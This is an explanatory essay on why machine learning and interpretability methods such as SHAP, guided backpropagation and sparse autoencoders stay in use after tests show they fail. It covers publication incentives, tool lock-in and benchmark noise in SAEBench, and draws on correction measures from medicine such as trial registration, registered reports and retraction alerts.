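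Corrections that do reach a large audience may come years late. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent publications, some of them six years old, in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. They concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had reported. By then, other researchers had spent years building on these algorithms.

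Vague claims can also protect a method. InstaHide is meant to let people train a model on private data without revealing the data. Carlini, who has refuted many defenses against adversarial examples, complained in 2020 that its inventors called it private "without ever saying what that means". Critics can't show that a method fails if nobody has said what it should do. The same complaint applies to interpretability papers that describe a method as making a model "understandable" without naming a task it should help with.

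Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some of their evidence is anecdotal or from personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed research on what happens to critiques. They also accept that each story probably has another side. Several members of the group are critics themselves. Francesco Orabona, for example, had argued that the central contribution of a prize-winning ICML 2023 paper was already eight years old, and the group cites this dispute as an example. Readers can easily confirm from the conferences' own rules that the procedures are missing. It is plausible that the field loses many valid refutations as a result, but nobody can count the critiques that people decided not to write.

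### What reviewers want from a negative result

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that reviewers pay too much attention to whether a new method beats the best existing one on a standard test. Official guidelines list originality and importance as criteria, but these are hard to judge, while a higher score is easy to see. A new method with a slightly higher score has a better chance of publication than a fair comparison of existing methods that took months to run.

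Better scores are often weak evidence that a model is more useful. Karl and colleagues cite a review of models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course. The review identified 2,212 studies, examined the 62 most promising closely, and found none of the models fit for clinical use. In several machine learning competitions, the winner's lead was smaller than the random variation in the scores.

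Karl and colleagues think that reports of failures in existing methods have a better standing, and get published more often, than reports of new methods that failed. Their article is an opinion piece, and they admit that conferences had rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results. Still, the distinction makes sense, because more people want to know about a fault in a tool they already use than about the failure of an idea they had never heard of.

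Schaeffer and colleagues say that reviewers of a critique often don't care about the paper being criticized and so see little value in correcting it. Kirsch submitted a critique to a journal that explicitly invites reproducibility studies and still had to argue hard against indifferent reviewers. Less often, a reviewer has ties to the criticized work and opposes the critique for that reason.

NeurIPS (2026) introduced "Negative Results" as one of five types that authors would choose from for a main-track paper. Its published examples included a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which showed why the usual explanations of how classical models generalize to new data fail for neural networks, and a proof that a risk score cannot, in general, meet several standards of fairness at once.

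The NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers set a high bar for negative results. A paper must explain its result through careful experiments, proofs or both, rather than only report that an experiment failed. The result must change how researchers approach an important question, and it must be surprising, which the guidelines define as running "counter to a popularly held understanding". The paper does not have to offer a solution.

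These rules are reasonable for a conference that can't print everything, but they favor some refutations over others. The first convincing failure of a popular method would qualify, but a second or third failure, on different data, would surprise fewer reviewers. Yet repeated independent failures, as in the earlier calculation, are the evidence that should change people's minds. A result may also be familiar to specialists but unknown to the doctors or engineers who use the method.

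Researchers who run such follow-up tests have other options. Under the guidelines for ordinary NeurIPS papers, new insights from evaluating existing methods are as valuable as new methods. NeurIPS also has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, and its *2026 Conference* website lists a call for reproducibility work.

Very few studies have measured how reviewers treat these papers. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on scientific rigour in machine learning and put 13.9% of them in a category for incentives and research about research. Most of the studies of this kind that they found count how often authors share their code. A direct test would compare the acceptance rates of refutations and new methods of similar quality. NeurIPS could begin this comparison now that authors label their submissions by type, although reviewers judge each type by different standards.

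### Incentives in interpretability

Interpretability researchers also lack an agreed test of success. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that this helps explain why findings in the field rarely change what anyone does. The team includes Byron Wallace and Sarah Wiegreffe, who took opposite sides in the 2019 dispute over attention weights. The paper calls research actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. For instance, a developer might remove faulty training data, or a doctor might overrule a diagnosis.

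In most of machine learning, researchers have to show that a new method improves on earlier ones in a standard test. Orgad and colleagues say that an interpretability paper can get published for the novelty of its method, without showing that the method is useful. Reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Researchers therefore have little reason to run the test that their method is most likely to fail.

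When interpretability researchers compare methods, they often include only other interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues call this "grading on a curve" and want comparisons with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or training the model further. A new sparse autoencoder can beat every earlier one and still be worse at steering a model than asking the model to behave differently. A comparison with ordinary alternatives could therefore turn an apparent success into a negative result, so researchers who propose a new method take a risk by including one.

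People outside the field could give researchers a reason to drop unhelpful methods by rejecting them, but few use the methods at all. Most techniques require specialist software, detailed knowledge of how models work, and access to the model's internal numbers, which companies usually keep secret for their most capable systems. Developers of interpretability methods therefore get little feedback from practical use.

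Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable. This is not an estimate for the whole field. The workshop's topic presumably attracted researchers who cared about practical use, which would make the figure too low, but counting a paper after a single reviewer's complaint could make it too high. They also cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that most citations of interpretability papers credit them with ideas rather than with changes to how people train, design or evaluate models.

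Not everyone thinks practical use is the right standard. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which techniques will become useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work should continue, would like researchers to track its practical results, and point out that interpretability is a young field. Bau's argument is a good reason to fund a method that has no immediate use, but a poor defence of one that people already use for a practical purpose after it has failed a test for that purpose.

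Much less is known about the influence of hiring and funding. In other fields, young researchers need more papers than they used to. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organization, which found that new recruits averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. If interpretability groups hire in a similar way, a student who spends a year checking someone else's method takes a risk, because the check may be hard to publish if it confirms the original result. But many interpretability researchers work at companies, which may care more about whether a method helps them build or test a model than about publication counts.

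Philanthropists also fund some of this work. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge grants from Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research, and a gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, as well as public funding. A donor who has backed one approach may want to see progress on it, and applicants may be reluctant to report that it has failed. But a donor who wants safer AI has a strong reason to find out early which methods don't work, and doesn't need the result to be publishable.

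A team that has spent years on one method has software, expertise and a reputation to lose. But a team can still cut back its work despite a large investment, as DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders after building and releasing a large set of them. In psychology, most of the articles that defended a refuted finding had no author connected with the original study. Personal investment probably makes some researchers slower to give up a method, but these examples suggest that it isn't the main reason so many others keep using it.

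### When critics are rewarded

Refuting other people's work can also be good for a career. The audit of deep reinforcement learning by Agarwal and colleagues won an award. Karl and colleagues mention a 1994 paper by Bengio and others that became famous for showing why some neural networks have trouble learning connections between distant parts of a sequence. The problem it described, in which the training signal fades as it passes back through many steps, became its own research topic. Conferences have also accepted critical papers in their main tracks, so some people see no need for the refutations track that Schaeffer and colleagues propose.

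These examples don't show that critics usually do well. Readers remember famous critiques but don't see those that reviewers rejected or that nobody wrote. Stories of neglected refutations have the opposite bias, since people with a grievance are more likely to tell them.

The successful critiques are all broad. Agarwal and colleagues covered more than 16 publications, and the audits of defenses against adversarial examples covered nine defenses and thirteen defenses. Zhang and colleagues challenged a common explanation of how neural networks learn. A critic who finds a badly tuned baseline in a single paper has much less to gain, even if the mistake is just as clear. When critics save up their refutations, as critics of adversarial defenses tend to do, other researchers build on each flawed paper in the meantime.

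Weak rewards for critics can't explain every case of continued use. Researchers published the negative results on saliency maps, attention weights and SAEs, and other researchers answered them in detail. Someone who still uses guided backpropagation without checking it could have read about the 2018 test at any time. For these methods, the incentives matter more after publication, because few researchers have a reason to repeat the tests on medical scans, for example, or to explain the results to the people who use the methods on them.

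## Software, benchmarks and training that keep methods in place

A researcher who knows that a method has failed a test may still find it the easiest one to use. The software is free, colleagues know how to interpret the output, and the standard benchmark already supports it. Tool lock-in is the continued use of a method because people have built software, data, skills and benchmarks around it.

### How an early lead can become permanent

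Economists have studied lock-in since the 1980s. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it.

Suppose researchers choose, one after another, between explanation tools A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. A researcher's preferred tool is worth 5 points to her and the other 2.5. Each earlier user adds 1 point to a tool's value, because there are more tutorials and more colleagues to ask. The first researcher prefers A, the second B, and the next three A. All five pick the tool they prefer, so A has four users and B has one. The sixth prefers B, but A is now worth 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 to her and B only 5 + 1 = 6, so she picks A. Everyone after her also picks A, and its lead keeps growing.

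The first tool to get three users ahead wins, and both start with an even chance. If A gets one user ahead, its chance of winning rises to two thirds, and if it gets two ahead, to five sixths.

In that example neither tool is better for everyone. Arthur also described a case in which everyone has the same preferences and the better technology still loses. This table shows some of the payoffs Puffert gives in *Path Dependence*.

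| Earlier users of the technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of technology A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of technology B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person picks A, which is worth 10 to her, while B is worth 4. A then becomes slightly more valuable, while B has no users and stays at 4. After 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen B instead. Someone would have to make up a difference of 15 points to persuade the next person to choose B, and the difference grows with every new user of A. For this reason, Arthur (1983) concluded in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small taxes or subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in.

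The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can often see which outcome would be better and act on it. For example, the owner of a better technology could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. Puffert replies that in the cases economists argue about, people usually could not foresee the payoffs. His reply applies well to interpretability, where researchers often adopt a method years before anyone tests it properly. Many of the methods are also free, so nobody would make much money by promoting a better one.

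### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the first touch-typing teachers used QWERTY machines. Offices then bought the keyboards that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn. David thought the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days.

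Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of their argument in *Reason* magazine, describes a Navy study of retrained typists. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%, while 18 retrained on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy report compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment himself. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis also cited ergonomic studies that put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at 2–6% at most.

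This objection is strong against the claim that a much worse keyboard won. It is weaker against David's account of how a standard stays in use, because Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of independent typing lessons, as Puffert points out. Railway track gauge is a better example of a standard that persisted for historical reasons. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge that George Stephenson adopted from horse-drawn coal carts, although engineers have usually preferred a wider one.

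The claim that QWERTY is an inferior keyboard has also persisted despite the evidence against it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix written in 2001 or later, presents QWERTY as an example of a market locked into an inferior technology. Galbraith and Kay were still correcting the misconception in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (2025), 35 years after Liebowitz and Margolis published their article.

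### Explanations in two lines of code

SHAP, the popular software for Shapley values, is easy to use, but checking whether its explanations are any good takes separate work. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows how to explain a trained model's predictions in two lines of code and chart the explanation with a third.

In May 2025, ClickHouse's *shap* showed 7.5 million downloads of the SHAP package in a month and 301 million in total. A year later, a leaderboard's page, also called *shap*, showed 12.3 million in 30 days. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap* warns that such figures may include automated software builds and copying between servers, so they don't measure the number of users, and part of the growth may be automated. Ecosyste.ms' *Projects* lists 203 packages that depend on SHAP, and people who use those packages may run it without having chosen it.

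SHAP's documentation does warn about one common mistake, which is reading Shapley values as causal effects. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, one of three pages in the *Topical Overviews* section, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate data on 10,000 subscribers, so they know the true causes of renewal, and train a model to predict who will renew. The Shapley values correctly show that the model gives customers who report more bugs a higher chance of renewing. But in the simulated data, reporting bugs has no effect on renewal, and running into bugs makes renewal slightly less likely. The model's pattern arises because people who need the product report more bugs and also renew more often.

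Dillon and colleagues warn against confusing the model with the world. The impossibility theorem described earlier shows that a Shapley value can also mislead people about the model itself. SHAP's PyPI page notes where its calculations are approximate, but it doesn't mention the theorem or any other published failure.

It does suggest plotting a feature's Shapley values for every case in the data, which is safer than reading a single value. In the earlier example, Ben's savings had a negative Shapley value although saving more would have helped him. A plot for many applicants would show the whole curve, including that it is rising at $10,000. This works less well when features interact, because applicants with the same savings then have different Shapley values, and a reader can't tell which curve applies to Ben.

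Captum, a library for models built with PyTorch, is less popular. In June 2025 code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* showed 228,803 downloads in a month and 51 dependent packages. Captum's *Attribution Algorithms* describes the plain gradient, which passed the 2018 randomization test, just before guided backpropagation, which failed it. The warning in Captum's code for guided backpropagation concerns only how programmers must set up a model's ReLU operations, which turn negative numbers into zero.

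Captum offers both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, and a user can replace the first with the second by changing a few words of code, so the software doesn't stop anyone from switching. Users probably stay with guided backpropagation out of habit, or because they want pictures that look like those in earlier papers.

### Ready-made sparse autoencoders and training

Switching is harder with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because someone has to train them. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 16 SAEs on a small Gemma 2 model, using 9.6 billion tokens (fragments of text) in total. Researchers can avoid this work by downloading Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's free collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. They can also browse SAE features on the Neuronpedia website without writing code.

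A free collection of SAEs influences which model people study as well as which method they use. Chanin tested SAEs mainly on Gemma 2, as did several of the teams whose results appeared earlier. Using the same model makes their results easier to compare, but some conclusions about SAEs may apply only to Gemma 2.

In 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team paused fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but kept using them as a tool. The same year, DeepMind published a technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, its second collection of SAEs. The collection makes it easier for other researchers to choose SAEs too.

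Courses and fellowships could have the same effect as typing lessons in David's account. A fellow with a few months to finish a project has good reason to pick a method that comes with software, trained SAEs and a supervisor who knows it. But fellowships also support critics. MATS, a training programme for researchers in AI alignment, helped fund Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks, and Shone and Dunlap's work on returning to single neurons came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. These two cases don't show what most fellows do, but they show that training in a popular method doesn't always stop people from questioning it.

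### Requests for "an explanation"

Some of the demand for explanations comes from people who don't study models. Dillon and colleagues list "getting stakeholder buy-in" among the uses of SHAP, meaning that an explanation can help persuade managers or customers to accept a model. Even an inaccurate explanation can do this, so people who use SHAP this way have little reason to stop when a paper reports that it fails.

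Regulators are learning about these methods too. Sheh (2026), in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, introduced SHAP to a book club of the NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators. The slides explain how to interpret Shapley values and also suggest some alternatives. This single talk is little evidence of what regulators require.

The wording of a requirement can strongly affect which methods stay in use. Suppose a regulator tells insurers to "explain" each customer's premium. A chart of Shapley values would satisfy the rule, but so would a much worse chart. If the rule instead required explanations to tell customers which changes would lower their premium, the insurer could test each explanation by changing the customer's details and running the model again, and a misleading one would fail. The vague rule also favours familiar methods, because an insurer that uses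 a new one first has to teach the regulator to read it. As in Arthur's model, each insurer that submits Shapley values makes them a more convenient choice for the next.

### A benchmark for one family of methods

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. It uses proxy metrics because nobody knows a language model's true features. In May 2026, Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, audited six of these metrics, including two versions of probing, a readability score and a test of editing facts. These are similar to the tests described earlier.

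The other two metrics involve switching off SAE features. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), testers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. They switch off the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they train a separate classifier for each of several professions. They switch off the features that matter most to one classifier and check that the others still work.

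Chanin first ran every metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs was noise. Scores from sae-probes, the more thorough version of probing, varied by about 0.2% of their average, while TPP scores with 50 features switched off varied by 23%. At that TPP setting, a comparison based on one run of each SAE is reliable only if the scores differ by at least 0.083, which is close to the average score of 0.094.

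Chanin then checked whether scores improve as an SAE learns, saving 28 versions of each of four very different SAEs during training. With 500 features switched off, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its usual setting of 10 features.

SAE designers usually compare much more similar SAEs, so Chanin also trained four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, running each three times from different random starting points. Only seven of the 34 scores examined distinguished the variants clearly enough to rule out chance, and four of those measured only how accurately the SAE rebuilt the model's activity. On many of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three sets of runs. A designer who trained each variant once could easily publish an improvement that was due to luck.

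The last test used artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it and compared their benchmark scores with two measures of true quality: how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones, and whether they were active at the right times. The table combines these results with the noise on the real SAE.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with matching the true features | Correlation with being active at the right times |
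|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.035 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| SCR, 10 features off | 0.17 | 0.031 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 features off | 0.35 | 0.086 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 500 features off | 0.35 | 0.039 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

At its usual setting of 10 features, TPP had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE's features matched the true ones. SCR looks acceptable at that setting, but it scored a perfect SAE, which Chanin built directly from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Probing was more reliable, but it stops separating better SAEs from worse ones once they are fairly good. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

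Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, and the evidence against them is strong because they failed on both real and artificial data. Support for the other metrics is weaker, since passing these checks doesn't prove that a metric measures quality on a real language model. Most of the tests on real data also used a single model.

The noise also matters for critics of SAEs. In the earlier comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, a fully trained SAE scored 0.72 on single-feature probing and one with random directions scored 0.69. If their test was as noisy as the one Chanin measured, that difference is too small to interpret, because noise can hide a real advantage of trained SAEs or create a false one.

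Benchmarks also have a problem that Orgad and colleagues called "grading on a curve", which less noise would not solve. A benchmark built for one family of methods ranks those methods against each other, so designers can report progress without explaining why anyone should use an SAE rather than a linear probe.

SAEBench's most reliable metric, sae-probes, comes from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAEs rarely beat ordinary probes. Designers can now use the same 113 datasets to show that one SAE is better than another. Chanin cites that study and similar ones as highlighting "the need for better SAE architectures". This is a reasonable conclusion for someone who designs SAEs, but the studies are at least as good a reason to use linear probes.

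### Shared tools also help critics

Chanin carried out the audit alone, which would have been much harder without a public SAE and a common set of tests. A critic who trains every SAE from scratch has to convince readers that the training went well. Defenders can't easily blame poor training when the critic uses an SAE that DeepMind trained and released. Chanin also published the code and the trained SAEs, so others can check the audit with little effort.

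Good software also makes smaller checks easier. In a progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls good tools "essential" for its research and reports replications and negative results that did not yet merit a full paper. In one of them, the team tested ghost grads, an Anthropic technique meant to reduce the number of SAE features that never become active. It did worse than the existing technique. The team modified it until it was competitive, but still saw no compelling reason to switch. In research on adversarial examples, standardized attacks similarly let a critic run the same basic test on dozens of defenses.

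Maintainers of popular software and benchmarks can also use them to spread corrections efficiently. SHAP's developers could add a warning about the impossibility theorem to the package's installation page, where it would probably reach many users who will never read the theorem. SAEBench's maintainers could likewise remove SCR and TPP from its standard tests, which would affect new papers sooner than waiting for every SAE designer to read the audit.

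## What has sped correction in other fields

Medicine and the social sciences have spent longer than machine learning looking for ways to correct mistakes faster. Some of their measures change the published record, for example by making researchers commit to a plan before they see their results. Others aim to change practice, for example by paying doctors less for a doubtful treatment. Researchers have tested a few of these measures in randomized trials, but for the rest, the only evidence is often that things improved after a new rule came in, which might have happened anyway.

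### Registering trials in advance

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers state what they will measure and which outcome will be the main one. Without that commitment, they can pick the main outcome after seeing the data. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to show an effect at the usual 5% threshold. A 1997 law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry. In 2005, leading medical journals began to require registration before a trial enrols its first patient.

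Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). All of the later trials but none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

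Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main one. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main one, nearly half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the share before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked some rival explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with another active treatment, which would have made a benefit harder to show, and companies had not stopped sponsoring them. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Registration and the later period coincide exactly in this sample, so their effects can't be separated, and Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot claim registration caused the change. Their list also shows that 12 of the 25 later trials had received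 their first funding by 1996, before the law that created the registry, so registration could only have fixed those trials' outcomes partway through.

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoids confusing the effect of registration with other changes over time. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 randomized trials published in December 2012. Findings were positive in 52% of the registered trials and 61% of the unregistered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and some design features, registered trials were 13% less likely to be positive, with a margin of error from 2% to 22%.

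This difference is much smaller than the one in heart research. It was also about the same for trials registered on time (13%) and late (12%). If committing in advance were what kept researchers honest, late registration should have had less effect. Odutayo and colleagues found little evidence of a difference.

Registration may still affect how large a benefit looks. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials of similar treatments within the same reviews. Trials not registered in advance tended to report larger effects, with odds ratios for a bad outcome averaging 0.81 times those of trials registered in advance. So if a trial registered in advance found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, a comparable trial without advance registration would typically find a cut of about 35%. The margin of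 error just includes no difference. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review of trials after knee replacement, found the same tendency. But the trials registered in advance were also better run in other ways, so the difference may arise more because careful researchers tend to register their trials than because registration improves the research.

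Many researchers ignore the registration rule, which limits its effect. *Registration of published randomized trials* pools earlier surveys and finds that about half of published trials were registered at all. In the surveys that recorded timing, only 676 of 4,272 trials (16%) were registered in advance.

### Accepting papers before the results exist

A registered report goes further than registration by also committing the journal to publish the paper whatever the result. Researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data, and the journal makes this commitment after reviewers have criticized the plan. The researchers therefore don't need a positive result to get published. According to the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format, 295 journals had adopted it within about eight years of its introduction in 2013.

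*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Part of this gap could come from the kinds of studies that researchers submit as registered reports. Many are replications of findings that people already doubt. But when Scheel and colleagues excluded direct replications, the share of positive results among registered reports rose only to 50%. Researchers may also choose the format for original ideas that they expect to fail, which the comparison can't rule out.

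Later comparisons matched papers more closely. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, paired each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found that 54% of the hypotheses in registered reports on sport and exercise were supported, against 79% in ordinary articles from the same journals and years. They had only ten registered reports. When they counted only the first hypothesis in each paper, as the psychology comparison had, the figures were 70% and 86%, a difference that could be due to chance.

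The promise to publish probably matters more than the written plan. Psychologists who post a plan online but submit their paper in the usual way seem to report positive results about as often as those who post none. Researchers also don't always follow their plans. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, a team led by Clayson traced 385 preregistered studies and registered reports. Of the 92 that had led to published papers, only 15 kept to every part of their plan.

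None of these comparisons assigned papers to a format at random. Still, registered reports are the best-supported way to get negative results published, because the mechanism is direct and the difference has appeared in several samples. They would suit a researcher who wants to check a popular method but fears that nobody will publish a failure. They do less about negative results that were published but overlooked.

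### Warnings attached to papers

Retraction notices help only if readers see them, and software can now show them to people as they write. Zotero, a free reference manager, has compared its users' libraries with the Retraction Watch database since 2019. It flags each retracted article and gives the reason for the retraction, according to TUB (2026), the library of Hamburg University of Technology. Users who try to cite a retracted paper get a warning and have to confirm the choice, according to Zotero's *Retracted item notifications with Retraction Watch integration*. EndNote, a commercial rival, added retraction alerts in November 2021, according to infoDOCKET's *EndNote Adds Retraction Watch Notification Integration* (2021).

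Nobody has tested these alerts in a randomized trial, but DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested something similar in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*. They randomly divided nearly 16,000 retracted articles into two groups. In early 2024 their program, RetractoBot, sent 246,749 emails to researchers who had cited articles in one group, and sent none about the other group. Over a year of follow-up, the two groups collected new citations at practically the same rate.

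Of the 15,667 email recipients who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions in question. People who had known may have been less inclined to answer, or more embarrassed to admit it. Even so, the survey is more direct evidence of awareness than the citation studies described earlier.

The emails told many people about retractions they hadn't known of, but this made no difference. The recipients had already cited a retracted article, and many of them would probably never have cited it again. The next person to cite it was often someone who had received no email. A reference manager can warn that person before they cite it. DeVito and colleagues suggest that such alerts may already be having an effect, in which case both groups in their trial would have benefited.

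Retraction also seems to reduce citations more when it comes early. In the large comparison by Kühberger and colleagues, papers retracted within two years of publication afterwards received 70% fewer citations a year than similar papers (1.53 against 5.09). Papers retracted later received 52% fewer (2.15 against 4.50). It may be easier to stop a paper from becoming a standard reference than to remove it from reading lists and reviews that already include it.

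Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes a case in which notices came very late. Four researchers followed citations of 172 clinical trial papers by one Iranian nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, attached some other notice to 79 and done nothing about the other 70. On average, the notices came five years after publication, when citations were at or near their peak. Citations then declined at similar rates with and without a notice. The researchers think their result applies generally, because the papers appeared in 65 journals. Jodi Schneider, who studies retractions, is less sure. The work of a single author is a narrow sample, and the much larger comparison by Kühberger's team found a clear effect.

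Failed replications lack even this system, since journals don't mark the original paper when someone fails to repeat its result. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Little Help to “Self-Correction”* describes Von Hippel's proposal that journals require authors to cite replications alongside the original finding and that search engines rank replications higher. He also wanted software that checks bibliographies for them. One such tool now exists, FORRT's *Replication Checker for Zotero*, a free plugin that looks up each paper in a user's library and labels those with failed or mixed replications. It labels, for example, the 2010 paper on "power posing", which claimed that expansive postures change people's hormones and appetite for risk. It is not yet known whether the labels change what people cite.

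### Getting doctors to stop

Few doctors change their habits because of a published study, so health services have tried guidelines, payment cuts, reports on doctors' own prescribing, and public campaigns.

In March 2008 NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, told dentists to stop giving antibiotics to patients at risk of endocarditis, a heart infection. Thornhill, Dayer and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of the NICE Guideline Recommending Cessation of Antibiotic Prophylaxis for Prevention of Infective Endocarditis*, found that prescriptions then fell by 79%. The response was unusually strong. The advice was simple, it came from one national authority, and dentists had little reason to resist it because they had earned nothing extra by writing the prescriptions.

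A later analysis by the same researchers found that endocarditis had increased faster than the earlier trend predicted, but they could not show that the drop in antibiotic use was the cause. In 2016 NICE changed its wording to say it did not recommend the antibiotics "routinely". As with hormone therapy, responding quickly to official advice helps only to the extent that the advice is right.

Cutting what doctors are paid for a treatment can also reduce its use quickly. American urologists once earned a large margin on injections that block male hormones in men with prostate cancer. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, cut its payments sharply in 2004 and 2005. Shahinian, Kuo and Gilbert (2010), in *Reimbursement Policy and Androgen-Deprivation Therapy for Prostate Cancer*, found that use fell by a third among men who were unlikely to benefit but did not fall significantly among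 men who clearly needed the drugs. A general decline in prescribing would probably have affected both groups, so this is better evidence that the payment cuts caused the drop than a before-and-after comparison would be.

Audit with feedback means measuring what doctors do and showing them the results, often alongside their colleagues' results. Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested it in an 18-month randomized trial with 47 American practices, reported in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016). Some doctors received monthly emails telling them whether they were among the "top performers" at avoiding unnecessary antibiotics. Others had to type a justification into the patient's record whenever they prescribed one.

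| Measure | Practice it targeted | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National guidance | Antibiotics before dental work in England | 10,277 prescriptions a month | 2,292 | None |
| Lower payment | Hormone-blocking drugs for men unlikely to benefit | 38.7% of patients | 25.7% | No significant fall among men who needed them |
| Emails ranking doctors | Unnecessary antibiotics for coughs and colds | 19.9% of visits | 3.7% | Other practices: 24.1% to 13.1% |
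| Written justification | The same | 23.2% of visits | 5.2% | The same |
| Choosing Wisely | Scans for simple headaches | 14.9% of patients | 13.4% | None |

The antibiotics trial shows how misleading a before-and-after figure can be. Prescribing fell by about 16 percentage points among doctors who received the emails, but it also fell by 11 points in the comparison practices, perhaps because those doctors knew they were being watched or because concern about antibiotics was growing. The emails therefore account for only about 5 points of the fall. By the same comparison, the written justifications reduced prescribing by only about 7 points.

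Gains of this size are typical. A Cochrane review of audit and feedback by Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues (2012) covered 140 randomized trials, and the median improvement was 4.3 percentage points. In a 2025 update with 292 studies, the average was about six points. Most of these trials tested whether feedback gets doctors to do more of something, so they are an imperfect guide to how well it persuades doctors to stop doing something.

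Choosing Wisely, a campaign started in the United States in 2012, asked medical societies to list tests and treatments that their members overused. In *Early Trends Among Seven Services Identified by the Choosing Wisely Campaign*, Rosenberg, Agiro and colleagues (2015) tracked seven of these services in insurance records. Scans for headache and heart scans for people with no heart problems became slightly less common. Use of two other services rose, including testing for human papillomavirus in young women, which went from 4.8% to 6.0%.

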